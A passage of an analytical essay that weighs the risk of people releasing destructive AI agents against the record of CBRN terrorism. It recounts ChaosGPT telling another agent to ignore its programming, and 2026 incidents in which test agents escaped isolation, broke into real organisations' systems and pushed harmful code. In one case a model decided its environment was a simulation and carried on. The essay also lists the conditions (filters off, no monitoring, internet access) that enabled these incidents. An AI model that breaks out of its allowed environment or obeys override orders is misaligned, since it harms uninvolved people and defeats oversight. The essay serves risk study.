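The third prediction is fairly firm for now, but the shortage of skill may be smaller than it was for biological weapons. Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel cites his 2006 study with Swati Pandey of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets, which found that more than half had attended university and all the masterminds had degrees. It also cites a study of 335 militants by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, who found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had attended university.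 An engineering degree is little help in growing bacteria, which al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo needed to do, but it is better preparation for running software.

The nearest equivalent to Ivins would be an employee of an AI company who has access to its strongest unreleased models. The CBRN record suggests that such a person would be rare and, for a while, much more dangerous than hundreds of amateurs.

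People who want to release an agent will find it easier to try again than Asahara did, since they lose little in a failed run and poison nobody. The evidence for this fourth prediction comes mostly from organisations. Arrest often stops lone plotters for good, although Brandon Baxter had already served a sentence for a bomb plot when prosecutors charged him over ricin in 2026.

The fifth prediction rests on the fewest cases, and it doesn't cover people who want to kill everyone. Switching to guns and bombs makes sense for someone who wants to kill an enemy, frighten a city or win a war, but no gun or bomb he could get would kill everyone.

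### The aim without the means

In April 2023 someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the agent as a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model prompt itself through a series of steps.

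ChaosGPT searched the internet for information on nuclear weapons, then tried to delegate some of the work to another GPT-3.5 agent. Futurism reports that the second agent replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, without success, and went back to searching. When Vice's article appeared, the project's only effect on the world was two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

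This fits the first two predictions well. The user had an extreme aim and a ready-made tool, and did no harm. Like some al-Qaeda recruits, the agent began by collecting information about nuclear bombs that it had no way to build.

But it is a poor test. The user posted the run on YouTube, and The Decoder thought one might call it either a macabre experiment or an entertaining one, so we can't tell how serious the user was. By the definitions used for CBRN plots, a public stunt like this would be closer to talk than to an attempted attack. The failure also depended on a weak model, since GPT-3.5 could not have done what Palisade's agents did three years later. Others may have tried since in private with better models.

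Even if ChaosGPT counts as a genuine attempt, the full formula behind the rule of three gives a ceiling of 95 percent on the success rate after a single failure. With only this case, we can't rule out that 19 out of 20 releasers would succeed. Anyone who expects releasers to fail is therefore relying on the CBRN record or the technical experiments, not on the history of AI releases.

### The means without the aim

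In 2026, agents from leading AI companies broke into real computer systems, although none of the companies intended harm. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, and the disclosures came in July and August. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compares three sets of incidents.

| Who was running the agents | What happened | Known effect |
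|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, during an internal security test | Agents got out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | About 17,600 actions over four and a half days before the company contained them |
| Anthropic and an outside testing partner | In six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the real internet and entered three organisations' systems | Code from one run reached 15 real machines belonging to uninvolved people |
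| AISI, during its own security tests | Agents took 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by one based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | One agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it |

The agents seem to have been completing their tasks, or appearing to, and the Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that they were pursuing a broader goal. OpenAI engaged two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face case. METR said its brief review would answer specific questions and would not be a full search for the root cause.

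In Anthropic's case, people had mistakenly left an internet connection open, although the instructions told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that one step would be a real attack if carried out on the real internet, but it concluded that the environment was a simulation and continued.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, called these events "in a sense" AI's "first felony", according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*. For releasers, it matters more that the capability appeared with no hostile person behind it. In 2010, Bergen similarly contrasted the Soviet Union, which could have destroyed the United States but never really meant to, with al-Qaeda, which wanted to kill millions of Americans but could not.

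The incidents are consistent with the third prediction, since the capable agents came from organisations with the best staff and the most computing power. They also fit how risks spread with earlier technology. The philosopher Phil Torres wrote in *Agential Risks* (2016) that a dangerous tool leads to catastrophe only when someone uses it "through error or terror". These incidents were errors, and the CBRN record of failed plots is no guide to how often errors will happen. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, is no guide either, because most of those runs probably had no open connection for the agent to misuse.

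For a releaser, the conditions of the incidents matter more than the rate. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three conditions in every incident: some of the safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. The companies and testers had deliberately arranged for the filters to be off and let the other two conditions happen. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model and sets it loose would have all three from the start.

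A releaser would still lack two things that the laboratories had. The first is a model as strong as theirs. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in its test environment and given up, so the attack seems to have needed a recent advance. The second is a task with a clear end point. The agents were trying to solve set problems, where an agent can tell when it has succeeded. An agent told to "destroy humanity" would have no such signal, and it isn't obvious that skill at set problems would carry over to a long, vague campaign against people who are fighting back.

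Open-weight models may soon be as strong as the ones in these incidents. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States may have only "nine to 12 months" to protect its critical infrastructure from AI-powered attacks. The Week quoted him in August 2026, so the period he gave ends around the middle of 2027. The half-year lag between closed and open models would suggest a date a few months earlier. His forecast, like the commission's, will be hard to score, because "may" is consistent with almost any outcome and he specified no event.

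### Does the comparison hold?

People who expect releasers to fail as terrorists did can cite expert judgment as well as a tally of cases. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) finds that the ambition of groups that aimed to threaten humanity's survival has "vastly outweighed" their capability. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, even looked for a device that would cause earthquakes, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. Gary Ackerman knows the record well because he helped to build START's data.

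On this view, the failures had human causes that software won't remove. Asahara's scientists at Aum Shinrikyo told him what he wanted to hear, and he started production before anyone had tested the product. A releaser with the same habits would start an agent before it worked and believe whatever it reported. The beliefs that make a person want everyone dead may also impair his judgement about what will work. Aum is the best example, though it is only one case.

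The opposing argument is that new technology could make mass destruction much easier. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn one that would let a small group easily destroy civilisation, but the urn may still contain one. He argues that if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from simple materials, a few people in a large population would use one, whatever the consequences for themselves. If he is right, past failures are evidence only about the technologies invented so far, and the rule of three's last assumption fails.

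Torres thought that writers on existential risk had studied the dangerous tools and neglected the people who might use them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative lists three beliefs that might make someone want to kill everyone: that he can bring on a prophesied apocalypse, that humanity is ruining the planet beyond repair, or that ending all life would end all suffering. People with these beliefs can't get what they want from an easier weapon, so they would not switch to guns and bombs as other plotters have.

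The small number of omnicidal people has been a protection, but easy copying of AI agents would remove much of it. Suppose one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, is omnicidal. Suppose also, as in the earlier invented example, that one person in 10,000 can build a suitable weapon and one in 20 can run a finished agent. There would then be less than a 1 percent chance that any of the 80 could build a weapon, but about four of them could run an agent that somebody else had published.

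In *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, an interview with Ackerman, Stone (2023) notes that Ackerman's paper with Kallenborn covers emerging technologies such as AI. The paper distinguishes three routes to existential harm: direct attacks; "existential spoilers", which wreck a defence against some other catastrophe; and "systemic harm", which weakens society as a whole. Someone who releases an AI agent might find the indirect routes easier, because an agent that could never kill millions by itself might still shut down hospitals during a pandemic.

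These arguments show that mass death from a released agent is possible, but not that it is likely, because the urn argument would apply equally to any new technology. To apply it to AI agents, somebody would have to show that an agent can kill on a large scale, and researchers have so far measured only how agents break into machines and spread. No one has reported physical harm from the 2026 incidents.

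The record seems to be a good guide to the typical releaser but a poor guide to the worst one. Most people who try in the next few years will very likely do little harm, because that prediction assumes only the ordinary obstacles of skill, patience and attention. Predicting that none of them will cause a disaster requires the stronger assumptions that no capable person will publish a destructive agent and that defenders can contain one if it appears. The history of CBRN terrorism doesn't test either assumption, because poisons and bombs couldn't be copied the way software can.

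Computer worms offer a partial test. Skilled people published destructive code and strangers reused it, causing billions of dollars in damage but no mass death. This is some reassurance about the harm that copying alone does, but those worms could not adapt, and their makers mostly wanted money, disruption or an advantage in a war.
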